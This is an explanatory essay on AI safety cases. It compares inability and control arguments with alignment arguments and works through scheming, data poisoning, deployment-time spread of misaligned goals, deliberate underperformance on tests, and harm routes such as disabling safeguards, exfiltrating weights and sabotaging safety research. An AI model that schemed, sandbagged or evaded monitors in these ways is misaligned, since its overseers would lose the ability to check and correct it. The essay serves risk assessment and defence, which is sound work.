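# Safety arguments that bound what an AI system can do instead of ruling out every way it could become misaligned

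## Why it is hard to show that no misaligned agency has arisen

Developers of advanced AI systems can argue that a system is safe in two broad ways. They can argue that it has good goals, so it would not cause a disaster even if it had the chance. Or they can make no assumption about its goals and argue that it could not cause a disaster, because it is not capable enough or because safeguards would stop it. The second approach is appealing largely because the first is so hard. Researchers have no agreed method for showing that an AI system has the goals its developers intended, and it could have ended up with other goals in several quite different ways.

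### Safety cases

Either way of arguing can take the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case needs an objective (usually a limit on risk), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. In the example the paper sketches, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million.

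Safety cases come from energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety assurance used to mean following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not lead developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. They have since spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, which describes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

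Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because good ones are hard to write or review. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe the inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, whose author wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend reading both side by side, with independent experts writing the risk case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called its own pilot document a "risk report" for a different reason. It was describing the level of risk as it saw it, without claiming to have met a level fixed in advance.

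The claim that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe is too vague to argue for directly, so Clymer and colleagues have developers break it down into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the system's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leaving the developer's servers, or the system developing a weapon of mass destruction. Developers then argue in the safety case that the probability of these outcomes during deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1 per cent.

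### How misaligned agency can arise

People can misuse an AI system to cause such outcomes, but the concern here is a system that causes them on its own initiative. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, call a system misaligned when its objectives differ from those its developers intended. Misaligned agency means that the system also plans and acts to achieve its own objectives. It is scheming if it does so covertly and strategically, hiding its goals and abilities from its overseers. A misaligned system that cannot hide its goals is a much smaller problem, since its developers may well notice and correct it.

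Misaligned agency is possible because nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system by hand. Programmers specify an objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model scores well on it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the resulting model might itself be a planner, searching through possible actions for those that score well on an internal objective. Training would have produced that internal objective only because it led to good scores, and it need not match the one the programmers specified. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, even though some people decide not to have children.

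A mismatch between the goal a model has learned and the one its developer intended may stay hidden until circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. The agent receives the same reward whether it has learned to reach the door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may competently go to the red objects. A model's abilities can thus carry over to new situations while its goal does not carry over as intended.

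A model could also behave well in training for strategic reasons. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a model that understands its own training process and performs well in it to gain power later. If good performance helps a model gain power, a very wide range of goals would motivate it to perform well, whereas the goals that produce good performance without this strategy are much more specific. Training might therefore produce a model with one of the many goals that lead to scheming. Carlsmith's subjective probability of this is about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. But he also notes that training might keep changing the model's goals however well it performs, which would defeat the purpose of scheming, and that the extra reasoning scheming requires might reduce performance,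 so that training selects against it.

Misalignment could also arise after training, while the system is in use. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how a model that starts out largely benign could pick up dangerous goals during its work. One copy might adopt such a goal in an unusual situation, and the goal might then reach other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet. The paper considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistent misalignment, though still quite unlikely with current models. As a mild precedent, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a time, an odd character trait that spread through its public posts. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, also from Redwood Research, adds that the worst goals might spread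 best because a copy with long-term ambitions has a motive to pass them on. It also acknowledges that the threat is speculative and that nobody has seen a clear example.

Finally, people can change a model. A developer or customer who fine-tunes it (trains it further for some purpose) may accidentally shift its goals. Someone may also plant corrupted examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes precautions against such data poisoning and acknowledges that the company cannot definitively rule it out.

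Older definitions of scheming covered only strategies that a model adopts during training. Balesni and colleagues deliberately define it more broadly, to include goals a model first acquires in deployment, because the countermeasures are largely the same wherever the scheming came from.

### Why excluding the pathways one by one is hard

Any one of the pathways is enough to produce misaligned agency, so a developer who has shown that training did not produce a strategic deceiver still has to rule out poisoned data. If a developer were 95 per cent sure of having excluded each of five independent pathways, the chance that all five were absent would be about 77 per cent (0.95 to the fifth power). With 99 per cent for each, it would be about 95 per cent. Shared causes would change these figures somewhat, but the developer could never be more confident that all five were absent than that any one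 of them was. If the safety case rested only on the absence of misaligned agency, the developer would have to keep the five probabilities to an average of 0.02 per cent each to be sure of meeting the 0.1 per cent threshold above. Nobody can measure such probabilities that precisely, and Balesni and colleagues expect that numerical risk estimates from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

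Each pathway also needs its own evidence. Anthropic's risk update sorts the possible sources of accidental misalignment by whether they would leave detectable signs in the later stages of training. Two should leave signs: training data that directly rewards a bad behaviour, and training data that rewards a narrow fault, which then generalises into something different and perhaps worse. Anthropic can look for both by inspecting its training environments and monitoring what the model does in them, though it reports that its checks did not catch every faulty environment in time. Three other sources would leave no such signs: bad behaviour left over from the initial training on large bodies of text, harmless-looking examples that together teach a harmful lesson, and a model that deliberately produces innocent-looking data. Anthropic regards the first two of these as less severe because it sees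 no reason why they should produce coherent or covert goals. That expectation is reasonable at present, but it is a judgement about how training generalises that inspecting the data would not confirm.

A developer also cannot be confident that the list is complete. (Anthropic's five sources differ from the pathways described above, and the company discusses spread during deployment in a separate part of its document.) Clymer and colleagues face this problem when they sketch an argument that several AI systems checking one another will not all fail together. They list the possible causes of joint failure, argue that each is unlikely, and are left with the possibility that the systems are only pretending to be aligned. They call their list illustrative and likely incomplete, and they rate the argument's maximum strength as only "moderate", partly because it is hard to know whether anyone has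 thought of everything. Recent practice suggests the worry is justified. According to Redwood Research, the safety documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark do not discuss the spread of misalignment during deployment. Anthropic's does, and Redwood Research broadly agrees with the analysis but complains that the company's overall risk assessment does not mention it.

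The hardest problem is that a patient misaligned model would behave as well as an aligned one. Hubinger and colleagues note that whether a system is a planner depends on its internal structure and cannot be settled by its inputs and outputs. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without trying to do anything.

How much a passed test should reassure us depends almost entirely on how often a scheming model would pass it, and we can't learn that from the pass itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of scheming starts at Carlsmith's 25 per cent and that an aligned model always passes. If a scheming model would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the probability of scheming only to about 23 per cent. If it would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability to about 3 per cent.

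Balesni and colleagues explain why a misaligned model could still pass most tests that appear to give it an opportunity to misbehave. The model may recognise the situation as a test. It may believe the opportunity is real but judge it too risky. Or it may act on its goals very rarely, say once in 10,000 opportunities. At that rate, 1,000 tests would turn up nothing about 90 per cent of the time, while a million similar opportunities in deployment would produce around a hundred incidents. More realistic tests are harder for the model to recognise, but they do little about the other two problems. Evidence from the model's internal workings would avoid these problems, but Balesni and colleagues consider arguments from interpretability, the study of those workings, to be at an early stage and mostly not yet validated.

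Anthropic believes that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden coherent misaligned goals across very heavy use. If they had such goals, someone should have seen warning signs by now, so the absence of signs is evidence that they did not. This argument seems right, but it depends on the models' limited ability to hide their goals, so it weakens as they improve. Anthropic itself gives the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than earlier ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was also less confident than Anthropic about the assessment of Opus 4.6. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, which suggests there may be others.

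Even a perfect test would only describe the model at the time of the test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that many AI agents drift from their goals under pressure from material in their context, although most of the models did extremely well on short, single-turn benchmarks. Such drift falls well short of scheming, but it shows that results from short tests may not hold in long deployments. Long-term memory would make this problem worse. Evaluators could perhaps build an artificial memory as large as the one a model will accumulate in use, but Redwood Research doubts they could reproduce the long chain of events that determines which memories survive.

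For reasons like these, Balesni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a safety case could not yet rest mainly on the claim that a model is aligned, though evidence of alignment could support a case based mainly on other arguments.

### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

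- An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with nobody trying to stop it. The robber is an infant.
- A control argument claims that the system could not cause the outcome given the safeguards around it. The robber is in jail.
- A trustworthiness argument, which Balesni and colleagues call an alignment argument, claims that the system would not cause the outcome although it could. The robber does not steal.
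- A deference argument claims that the system is safe because credible AI advisers judge it to be so. The head of the security service vouches for the diamond.

They expect developers to move through these arguments in order as AI systems become more capable. The difficulty of ruling out every pathway to misalignment applies directly to trustworthiness arguments. It also applies to deference arguments, because an adviser's judgment is of little use unless the adviser is trustworthy. Inability and control arguments start from what the system can do, so they don't have to explain where its goals came from. However, they do depend on tests of ability, which a misaligned model might fail on purpose.

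## Bounding the outcome instead of excluding each cause

A developer who cannot rule out every pathway to misaligned agency can still try to limit what a misaligned system could do. A safety argument is pathway-agnostic if its conclusion should hold whichever pathway has occurred. To make such an argument, the developer picks an unacceptable outcome and argues that its probability is below some limit if the system is misaligned and acting on its goals. The limit must hold for each pathway separately, including those nobody has thought of, and the developer may not assume that any particular pathway is absent or unlikely.

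Developers can bound the risk of an outcome without knowing how a system might have become misaligned. They assume that the system wants the outcome and pursues it as well as its abilities allow, then argue that it would still very probably fail. A real model with milder or vaguer goals should be no more likely to succeed. An average risk across causes of misalignment would not be enough, because the risk could differ greatly between them. For example, models misaligned by faulty training rewards might cause the outcome one time in 1,000, while a model with a planted trigger might cause it far more often. The 1 in 1,000 figure would only help a developer who already knew that faulty rewards were the cause.

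### Which probability each argument lowers

Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming into three factors (the bar means "given that"):

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(causes the outcome | will scheme)

The probabilities cover the system's whole lifecycle, because a model that helps with its developer's own research could do damage before anyone releases it.

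An alignment argument lowers the middle factor, P(will scheme | can scheme), for example by showing that the training process is unlikely to produce schemers. A pathway-agnostic argument sets that factor to 1, which assumes that any system able to scheme does so. Because no probability is above 1, the resulting product is an upper limit on the risk. However, this approach ignores any good evidence the developer has about the model's goals. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to scheme, a 20 per cent chance of scheming if it can, and a 0.1 per cent chance of then causing the outcome. The risk is 0.01 per cent, but setting the middle factor to 1 gives an upper limit of 0.05 per cent.

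Developers then have two factors left to work on. One is P(can scheme), which is low if the model cannot work out that someone with opposing goals oversees it, or cannot respond by biding its time, evading the oversight or changing the overseer's goals. Balesni and colleagues treat this ability as a prerequisite for harm from scheming, but a model could do similar damage without it. For example, someone could fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, even if the model could not devise that plan itself. The developer would then have to argue that nobody has tampered with the training data, that the model could not cause the harm even after such tampering, or that safeguards would catch it. The first of these arguments rules out only one pathway, so a low P(can scheme) does not by itself give a fully pathway-agnostic argument. P(can scheme) is also unlikely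 to stay low. Balesni and colleagues judged in 2024 that frontier models were on the verge of this kind of reasoning, though only in a form that people could easily oversee.

Most of the weight therefore falls on P(causes the outcome | will scheme), the factor that inability and control arguments both aim to lower.

Suppose a developer knows of six pathways to misaligned agency, has evidence that each has at most a 2 per cent chance of having occurred, and allows another 5 per cent for unknown pathways. The chance of misaligned agency is then at most 17 per cent (6 × 2 + 5), whether or not the pathways share causes. Cutting the figure for each known pathway to 0.1 per cent would only reduce the limit to 5.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the guess about unknown pathways. If the developer instead shows that a model trying to cause the outcome would succeed with a probability of at most 0.1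 per cent, the risk from scheming is at most 0.1 per cent, regardless of how the model came to scheme or how likely that was.

The 17 per cent and the 0.1 per cent measure different things, because many misaligned models would never cause a catastrophe. But a developer whose safety case rests only on the absence of misalignment has no argument about what a misaligned model would do, and so has to count the whole 17 per cent as risk.

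The 0.1 per cent figure is also hard to establish. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument for it contains a serious mistake, and that a scheming model would then succeed half the time. The limit rises to about 2.6 per cent, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Evidence about the model's goals then becomes valuable again. If the chance of misaligned agency is at most 17 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.44 per cent. The developer has in effect replaced doubt about unknown pathways with doubt about a single argument, which is an improvement if the argument is easier to check than the pathways were.

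### Pathways and harm routes

A pathway is a way a system could become misaligned. A harm route is a way an already misaligned system could cause an unacceptable outcome. Poisoned training data is a pathway, while a model copying its own weights to an outside server is a harm route. The two are easy to confuse, partly because one event can be both. If a model corrupts its successor's training data, it is taking a harm route, and the corrupted data is a pathway for the successor. The field's terminology adds to the confusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, uses "pathways to harm" for broad areas of risk, sorted partly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions.

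A developer making a pathway-agnostic argument doesn't have to list the ways a model could become misaligned, but usually still has to list the ways it could cause harm. Balesni and colleagues give seven examples, which they say are not exhaustive, of how scheming could lead to unacceptable outcomes. These include disabling the safeguards around the model, sabotaging safety research, persuading a company's leaders to weaken its safety tests, and gaining control of weapons. Yet their inability arguments depend on the developer having identified every ability that could lead to harm, and their control arguments depend on it having identified every unacceptable outcome. They note that there is no agreed procedure for making sure that such an analysis is complete, so a developer may miss a route to harm just as it could have missed a cause of misalignment.

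This is probably still progress. A developer can try out a suspected harm route by giving the model a harmless version of the task, called a proxy task, and seeing how far it gets. There is no comparable way of trying out whether training has produced a patient deceiver. Many harm routes also have a step in common. For example, a model cannot run copies of itself on outside servers unless its weights get there, so a reliable limit on outgoing data would block every route of that sort, including routes nobody had listed. (This is why a pathway-agnostic argument only *usually* needs the full list.)

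However, the way a model becomes misaligned can affect the ways it could cause harm. Someone who plants a trigger in a model presumably intends to use it, so a model misaligned in this way may have a human accomplice. If a goal spreads between copies during deployment, many systems may be misaligned at once. A developer who has only worked out what a single model could do by itself has not covered either possibility, so the safety argument still depends on how the misalignment arose.

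### Guards in conventional engineering

Engineers have long used this approach with components they do not trust. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss geofences, which keep a vehicle or aircraft inside a permitted area, and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. In both cases, a complicated system controls normal operation, and a much simpler guard intervenes when it detects a dangerous state. The guard responds to the dangerous state itself, so it works the same way whether a software bug, a broken sensor or sabotage caused that state. A safety case that takes what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "pure" dependability view does not rely on the AI being trustworthy.

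The safety of the whole system then depends on a few claims about the guard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) works through an example in which one sensor uses machine learning. The guards must detect when the system may be about to leave its permitted range of operation, and a recovery action must be able to bring it back soon enough. Engineers need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, so the guards in the example don't use machine learning, which might make their behaviour impossible to verify. The template also acknowledges that tight limits may make the machine-learning component less effective.

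Some organisations already treat generative AI in a similar way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study across several industries, identified four approaches to trust, one of which is to isolate a model that the organisation regards as inherently untrusted. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) gives a reason to prefer isolation, namely that alignment may fail under pressure, whereas permission controls do not depend on the system's internal state. This is true of the permissions themselves, but whether they hold still depends on the model, which may be able to get round them.

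Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They consider the alignment of opaque AI systems intractable and want engineers to focus on using AI safely instead of making it safe. But they also explain why guards alone may not be enough.

The guard may itself need AI. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning, so it may contain the same sort of untrusted component as the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a different AI system for the guard, in the hope that the two will not fail together, but they accept that nobody can validate this independence. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes how an error in a robot's learned model of its surroundings can lead to a dangerous plan. If the safety monitor relies on the same model, the same error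 may cause it to pass that plan as safe.

A guard also needs a definition of danger. A reactor has a maximum safe temperature, but there is no similar measurement for a general-purpose assistant that writes software or carries out research. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it is hard to specify a correct output or check for one. Harm also doesn't always involve a failure that a guard could detect. A model may help someone design a weapon while working exactly as its designers built it to. In complex and tightly connected systems, accidents can happen even when no component is faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for artificial general intelligence, which they thought remote in 2025.

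Engineers might find that a reactor's shutdown system fails in one emergency out of 1,000, but those emergencies arise by chance. A misaligned model could look for the one situation in which its safeguards fail and bring it about. A failure rate measured on accidents is therefore a poor predictor of how often safeguards will fail against a deliberate opponent, so control arguments rely on red teams.

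Bloomfield and Rushby seem too quick to dismiss work on the AI itself. If the guard contains AI, its designers need either a reason to trust that AI or another guard to check it.

### Whether assuming the worst is always cautious

Clymer and colleagues call control arguments conservative because developers assume that some of the models and users pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. This assumption is cautious for a single misaligned model acting alone, but less obviously so when the harm is an honest mistake, when a malicious person works with a misaligned model, or when many copies of a model fail together.

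Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a case in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. In their example, a system running a power grid overloads a transmission line, not knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut. A developer can rule out both deliberate and accidental power cuts by showing that *no* behaviour of the system could cause one, perhaps because a separate device limits the load on every line. Showing only that the model could not plan a power cut does not rule out accidents, since the model in the example had no plan. Similarly, a monitor that looks for signs of bad intent will find none in a mistaken model. The worst-case assumption therefore covers mistakes when a safeguard blocks the outcome itself, but not when the argument depends on the model's planning or intentions.

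This gap may not matter much for the most severe outcomes. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They suggest introducing systems in stages, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes and checking their actions before they take effect. They also suggest making AI systems more capable so that they make fewer mistakes, but this would weaken an inability argument.

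Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They would start with separate precautions against misuse and misalignment, and leave precautions designed for the combination to future work. But limiting each risk separately does not limit the combined risk. Suppose a developer has shown that a misaligned model acting alone has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, and that the same limit applies to a malicious person using an obedient model. A misaligned model and a malicious person working together might do much better, because the person can supply money, physical work and access to buildings, while the model supplies expertise and might offer help that the person would not have thought to request.

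How the developer frames the worst-case assumption determines whether it covers a user who willingly helps an AI system cause harm. Balesni and colleagues exclude misuse and concentrate on scenarios in which the AI system is the main actor, although they include models that persuade or coerce people. A safety case with that scope would miss a willing accomplice. Clymer and colleagues apply the assumption to users as well as models, and they count catastrophes that the two cause together. Their version covers willing accomplices, provided that the red team tests users and models working together.

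The case of many copies is harder. Clymer and colleagues imagine a strict developer who withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt at catastrophe. The outcome then occurs only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent and come one after another, the probability of this is

P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

where both probabilities refer to a single attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of detection. The risk is then about 0.2 per cent, however many attempts the systems might go on to make. (Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not really independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards.) But if 1,000 copies each make such an attempt at the same moment, the developer has no time to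 react to the failures. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, if their chances of success are still independent.

Copies acting together might also be able to do things that none could do alone, such as combining their knowledge to develop a weapon. If hospitals or power grids depended on them, they could threaten to stop work all at once. Clymer and colleagues think it would be challenging to test such possibilities directly, for example by training 1,000 systems to take over a mock company. They suggest measuring how the quality of the systems' joint work changes as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and monitoring the systems for illicit communication. Assuming the worst of all the copies together covers failures that a developer would miss by considering one system at a time, but it makes the safety argument much harder to support with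 tests.

A developer also can't assume that every AI system is working towards the catastrophe. Some safeguards are AI systems themselves, such as a watchdog model that filters an agent's actions, and they would be useless under that assumption, so the developer has to treat some of the systems as safe. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to list the combinations of models that might misbehave together and estimate the probability of each. They would base those estimates on trustworthiness arguments, which a pathway-agnostic approach should make unnecessary. And since a goal that spreads from copy to copy could reach both the agent and its watchdog, a developer making these estimates would again have to ask how misalignment arises.

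## Arguing that the model could not do the harm if it tried

An inability argument assumes that there are no safeguards, so it does not depend on whether safeguards can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to imagine that the AI system is running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or that anyone can download and modify it. The developers then argue that the system still could not cause the unacceptable outcome.

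Balesni and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. A few such arguments need no testing. For example, the design of GPT-2, an early language model, shows that it cannot process sound. But nobody can tell from the design of a modern general-purpose model whether it could break into a computer network, so developers have to set it tasks and see whether it fails.

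### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues break the standard argument into six premises:

1. A red team has identified strategies that the system or its users could follow to cause the outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do the tasks would be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them, for example on demonstrations by people.
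4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability at these tasks.
5. The system will stay unable to do them throughout its deployment, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the system and its users.

The red team needs proxy tasks because trying the real strategies would be dangerous. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, terrorists ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, and the proxy task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. In another, AI systems earn money and copy themselves across the internet until they build up large financial resources, and the proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

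Proxy tasks can give strong evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability, but not that it has one. A system that could run a profitable business online could surely open an account, so a system that can't open one is very unlikely to get rich. But a system that can open an account may still be bad at business. Failing an easy proxy task is therefore good evidence of inability, but capable systems soon pass such tasks. Harder tasks remain useful for longer, but failing them is weaker evidence, because a system might be able to cause the outcome without being able to do them.

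Showing that a system lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one, which takes only a single success. Developers have to argue that no prompt, tool or further training would have produced a success, and researchers still don't know how far fine-tuning can establish this.

Even a sound test result can go out of date. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that cannot develop a biological weapon when its developers test it, but works out the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Developers can keep testing the system after release, but this helps only if they can withdraw it when the results change, which they can't do if anyone else has a copy of its weights. An argument that started by assuming nothing restricts the system therefore comes to depend on keeping the weights secure. A developer who publishes the weights can't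 withdraw the system, so they have to forecast how much other people might improve it.

The red team will miss some strategies. Clymer and colleagues are particularly concerned about scaffolding, the software and techniques that help a model use its abilities, for example by having it work through a problem in steps. New scaffolding has greatly improved what models can do, and a red team is unlikely to find the best version for every task. The model might also think of strategies that the red team did not. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well the model can plan, so the claim that it can't do the harm would rest partly on a claim that it can't plan well. This seems reasonable for a model that plans badly, but it doesn't help if the model plans better than the red team.

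Their main remedy for these uncertainties is a margin of safety. Developers test the model on much easier versions of the dangerous task, and if it fails those too, small mistakes in the tests or modest improvements in scaffolding should not matter. GPT-2, for example, has an enormous margin. Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument could be sufficient on its own if the margin is large enough. However, they rate it as weak for more advanced systems, because they expect that a system useful enough to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, measured by its value, would also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as supporting itself financially online.

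### From abilities to test results

Balesni and colleagues describe the testing in four steps. Evaluators first draw a graph of the abilities that could lead to the outcome, with arrows showing which abilities depend on which others. They then choose tasks that measure the abilities, run the tasks, and turn each result into a probability that the model can do that task. Finally, they combine these probabilities into one for the dangerous ability as a whole. Evaluators usually draw no graph and assign no probabilities, but Balesni and colleagues think most tests of dangerous abilities follow this procedure implicitly.

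The chance that a model could cause harm is hard to estimate because abilities tend to improve together. Suppose that causing an outcome takes three abilities and the model has a 30 per cent chance of having each. If the three are independent, the chance that it has them all is 2.7 per cent. But if any model with one of them has all three, the chance is 30 per cent, and a developer who doesn't know how the abilities are related can't claim a lower figure. Each additional route to harm then adds to the total, just as each extra pathway adds to the chance of misaligned agency.

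The calculated total leaves out any route to harm that is missing from the graph, however dangerous that route is. Balesni and colleagues point out that tests designed to assess human misuse do not usually cover sabotage of AI research or attempts to persuade powerful people to take extreme actions. A developer who reuses those tests to argue that a misaligned model would be harmless has to add these abilities to the graph.

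The tasks must also cover every ability in the graph. Otherwise, the developer needs good reason to think that a model that fails the existing tests would also fail the missing ones, but it is often unclear how ability at one task carries over to another.

Finally, the tasks must be realistic enough to predict what the model could do in use. Work that lasts a long time or involves people or large computer systems is difficult to reproduce in a test. Some abilities might only appear when a model deals with millions of people and other AI systems. More varied tasks and outside scrutiny would help, but Balesni and colleagues consider some gap between tests and real use unavoidable and expect it to grow as models take on more complex work.

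Repeating a test reduces statistical uncertainty but can't close these gaps. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and the result still applies only to that task.

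### A worked example from cyber security

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could connect a general claim about cyber risk to particular test results. The table follows one branch of the argument from top to bottom. Each claim supports the one above it if the assumption beside it holds.

| Claim | Assumption linking it to the claim above |
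| --- | --- |
| The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | (top claim) |
| Conventional kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk. | The developer would notice new kinds of attack and respond in time. |
| The system cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. | The developer has chosen the right combinations of attacker, method and target to examine. |
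| The system does not raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level on two sets of security exercises. | The exercises and the pass marks reflect real-world performance. |
| The system scores below the pass mark in an automated test with some human oversight. | The tests cover the ways an attacker might use the system, and they bring out its full ability. |

The test results are at the bottom of the branch, along with independent reviews of how the evaluators obtained them. The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver uses security skills to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass marks, evaluators would ideally measure how well people at each skill level do without the system, but volunteers in a study don't have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers.

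Goemans and colleagues attach doubts, or defeaters, to many of these steps. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer would not know to test for them, though government agencies could help with this. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose exercises the model will fail, a problem outside reviewers could help with. Scoring skills separately may also miss what a model could achieve by combining them. A few assumptions have no support, such as the assumption that nothing about the proxy tasks matters except the choice of exercises and pass marks.

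Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the attacks that need the least skill, to avoid examining every possible attack. If the system cannot help with those, it probably can't help with more sophisticated ones either. This shortcut is sensible if attacks that are harder for people are also harder for AI systems. But a model could be bad at tasks a beginner finds easy and still excel at one that most experts can't do, so failing the easy tests would be weak evidence that it can't help with harder attacks.

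The shortcut also doesn't cover completely new kinds of attack, because nobody can test for an attack nobody has thought of. For these attacks, Goemans and colleagues drop the inability argument and have the developer watch for new threats, update the safety case and withdraw the system in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm might happen too quickly for this to work, and that developers would be reluctant to withdraw a product.

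This template is about AI systems that help human attackers, and it would need substantial changes to cover a misaligned model acting for itself, perhaps for weeks and in many copies. Its pass marks depend on how much the system improves a person's performance. Goemans and colleagues consider the possibility that a model fails a test on purpose less relevant to misuse, but it would be central to a case about misalignment. They leave autonomous AI attackers to future research, and they describe the difficulty of knowing whether a safety analysis is complete as "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

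### Testing for abilities that every covert harm route needs

In 2025 Google DeepMind tried to avoid this problem in an argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every way of causing severe harm requires a particular ability, a developer can test for that ability instead of trying to list all the ways.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part argument by DeepMind. DeepMind first claimed that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness here means knowing facts about language models and the setting the model is running in, being able to use those facts, and seeking out more. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

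DeepMind justified the stealth requirement by comparing models with human employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as good as those people at avoiding notice. On situational awareness, DeepMind cited researchers who argue that a model has to understand its circumstances to deceive its overseers deliberately.

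There are good reasons to think a model could not do severe harm even if it tried. Large companies give thousands of employees access to important systems, and those employees rarely cause a catastrophe on purpose. Most plans for doing enormous harm take many steps, and somebody is likely to notice if the person carrying them out makes no effort to hide. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also set a very high bar for severe harm, counting only what would significantly harm humanity. They don't give an exact threshold, but they exclude anything that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash.

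If both abilities really are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. The risk then has a simple upper limit:

P(could cause severe harm) ≤ P(the two abilities are not both necessary) + P(has both abilities)

The chance that the model has both abilities can't be greater than its chance of having the less likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 5 per cent chance of having the stealth and a 10 per cent chance of having the awareness. Its chance of having both is then at most 5 per cent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that severe harm doesn't require both, the upper limit on the chance of severe harm is 25 per cent, and better tests of the model could reduce it only to 20 per cent. DeepMind's approach doesn't require a complete list of routes to severe harm, but it does require confidence that all of them depend on both abilities.

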